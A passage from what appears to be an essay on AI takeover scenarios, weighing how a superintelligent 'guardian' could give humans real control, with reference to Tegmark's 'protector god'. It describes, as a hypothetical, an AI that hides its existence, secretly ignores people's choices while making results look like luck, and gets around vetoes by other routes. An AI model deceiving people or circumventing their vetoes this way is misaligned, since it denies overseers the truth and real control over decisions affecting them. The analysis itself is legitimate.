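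This is the best of the three replies for rights whose misuse harms only a few people, since it doesn't require the rights to be small. It doesn't help with weapons or rival superintelligences, where one misuse could be a catastrophe. It also works only if people can take back the control they gave up. Otherwise one generation's decision to trust the guardian would bind the next, and the effects of a lapse in attention could become permanent.

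The dilemma is therefore hardest to escape when people want control over shared dangers or over whether the guardian stays. Even rare mistakes could then be disastrous, but a guardian that took no risks would leave people with no real say.

### What the guardian cannot hide

Tegmark's "protector god" avoids the dilemma by deceiving people. It hides so well that many doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their lives. It could let every patient adjust her score, then ignore the adjustments and make the results look like luck.

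An open guardian could not rely on the comfort that such false beliefs can give. If it let patients adjust their scores, it would have to tell nearly all of them that the adjustment could not get them treated. If it got around a veto by reaching the same result another way, it would have to admit that too.

Hiding also has drawbacks. Tegmark notes that the protector god must allow some preventable suffering to stay hidden, and that people can use only technology they are able to reinvent and understand, perhaps with subtle hints. It could not give people a cure that human scientists had no way of discovering. An open guardian could, and it could also tell patients how it decided who would get the cure and what they could do to change its decision.
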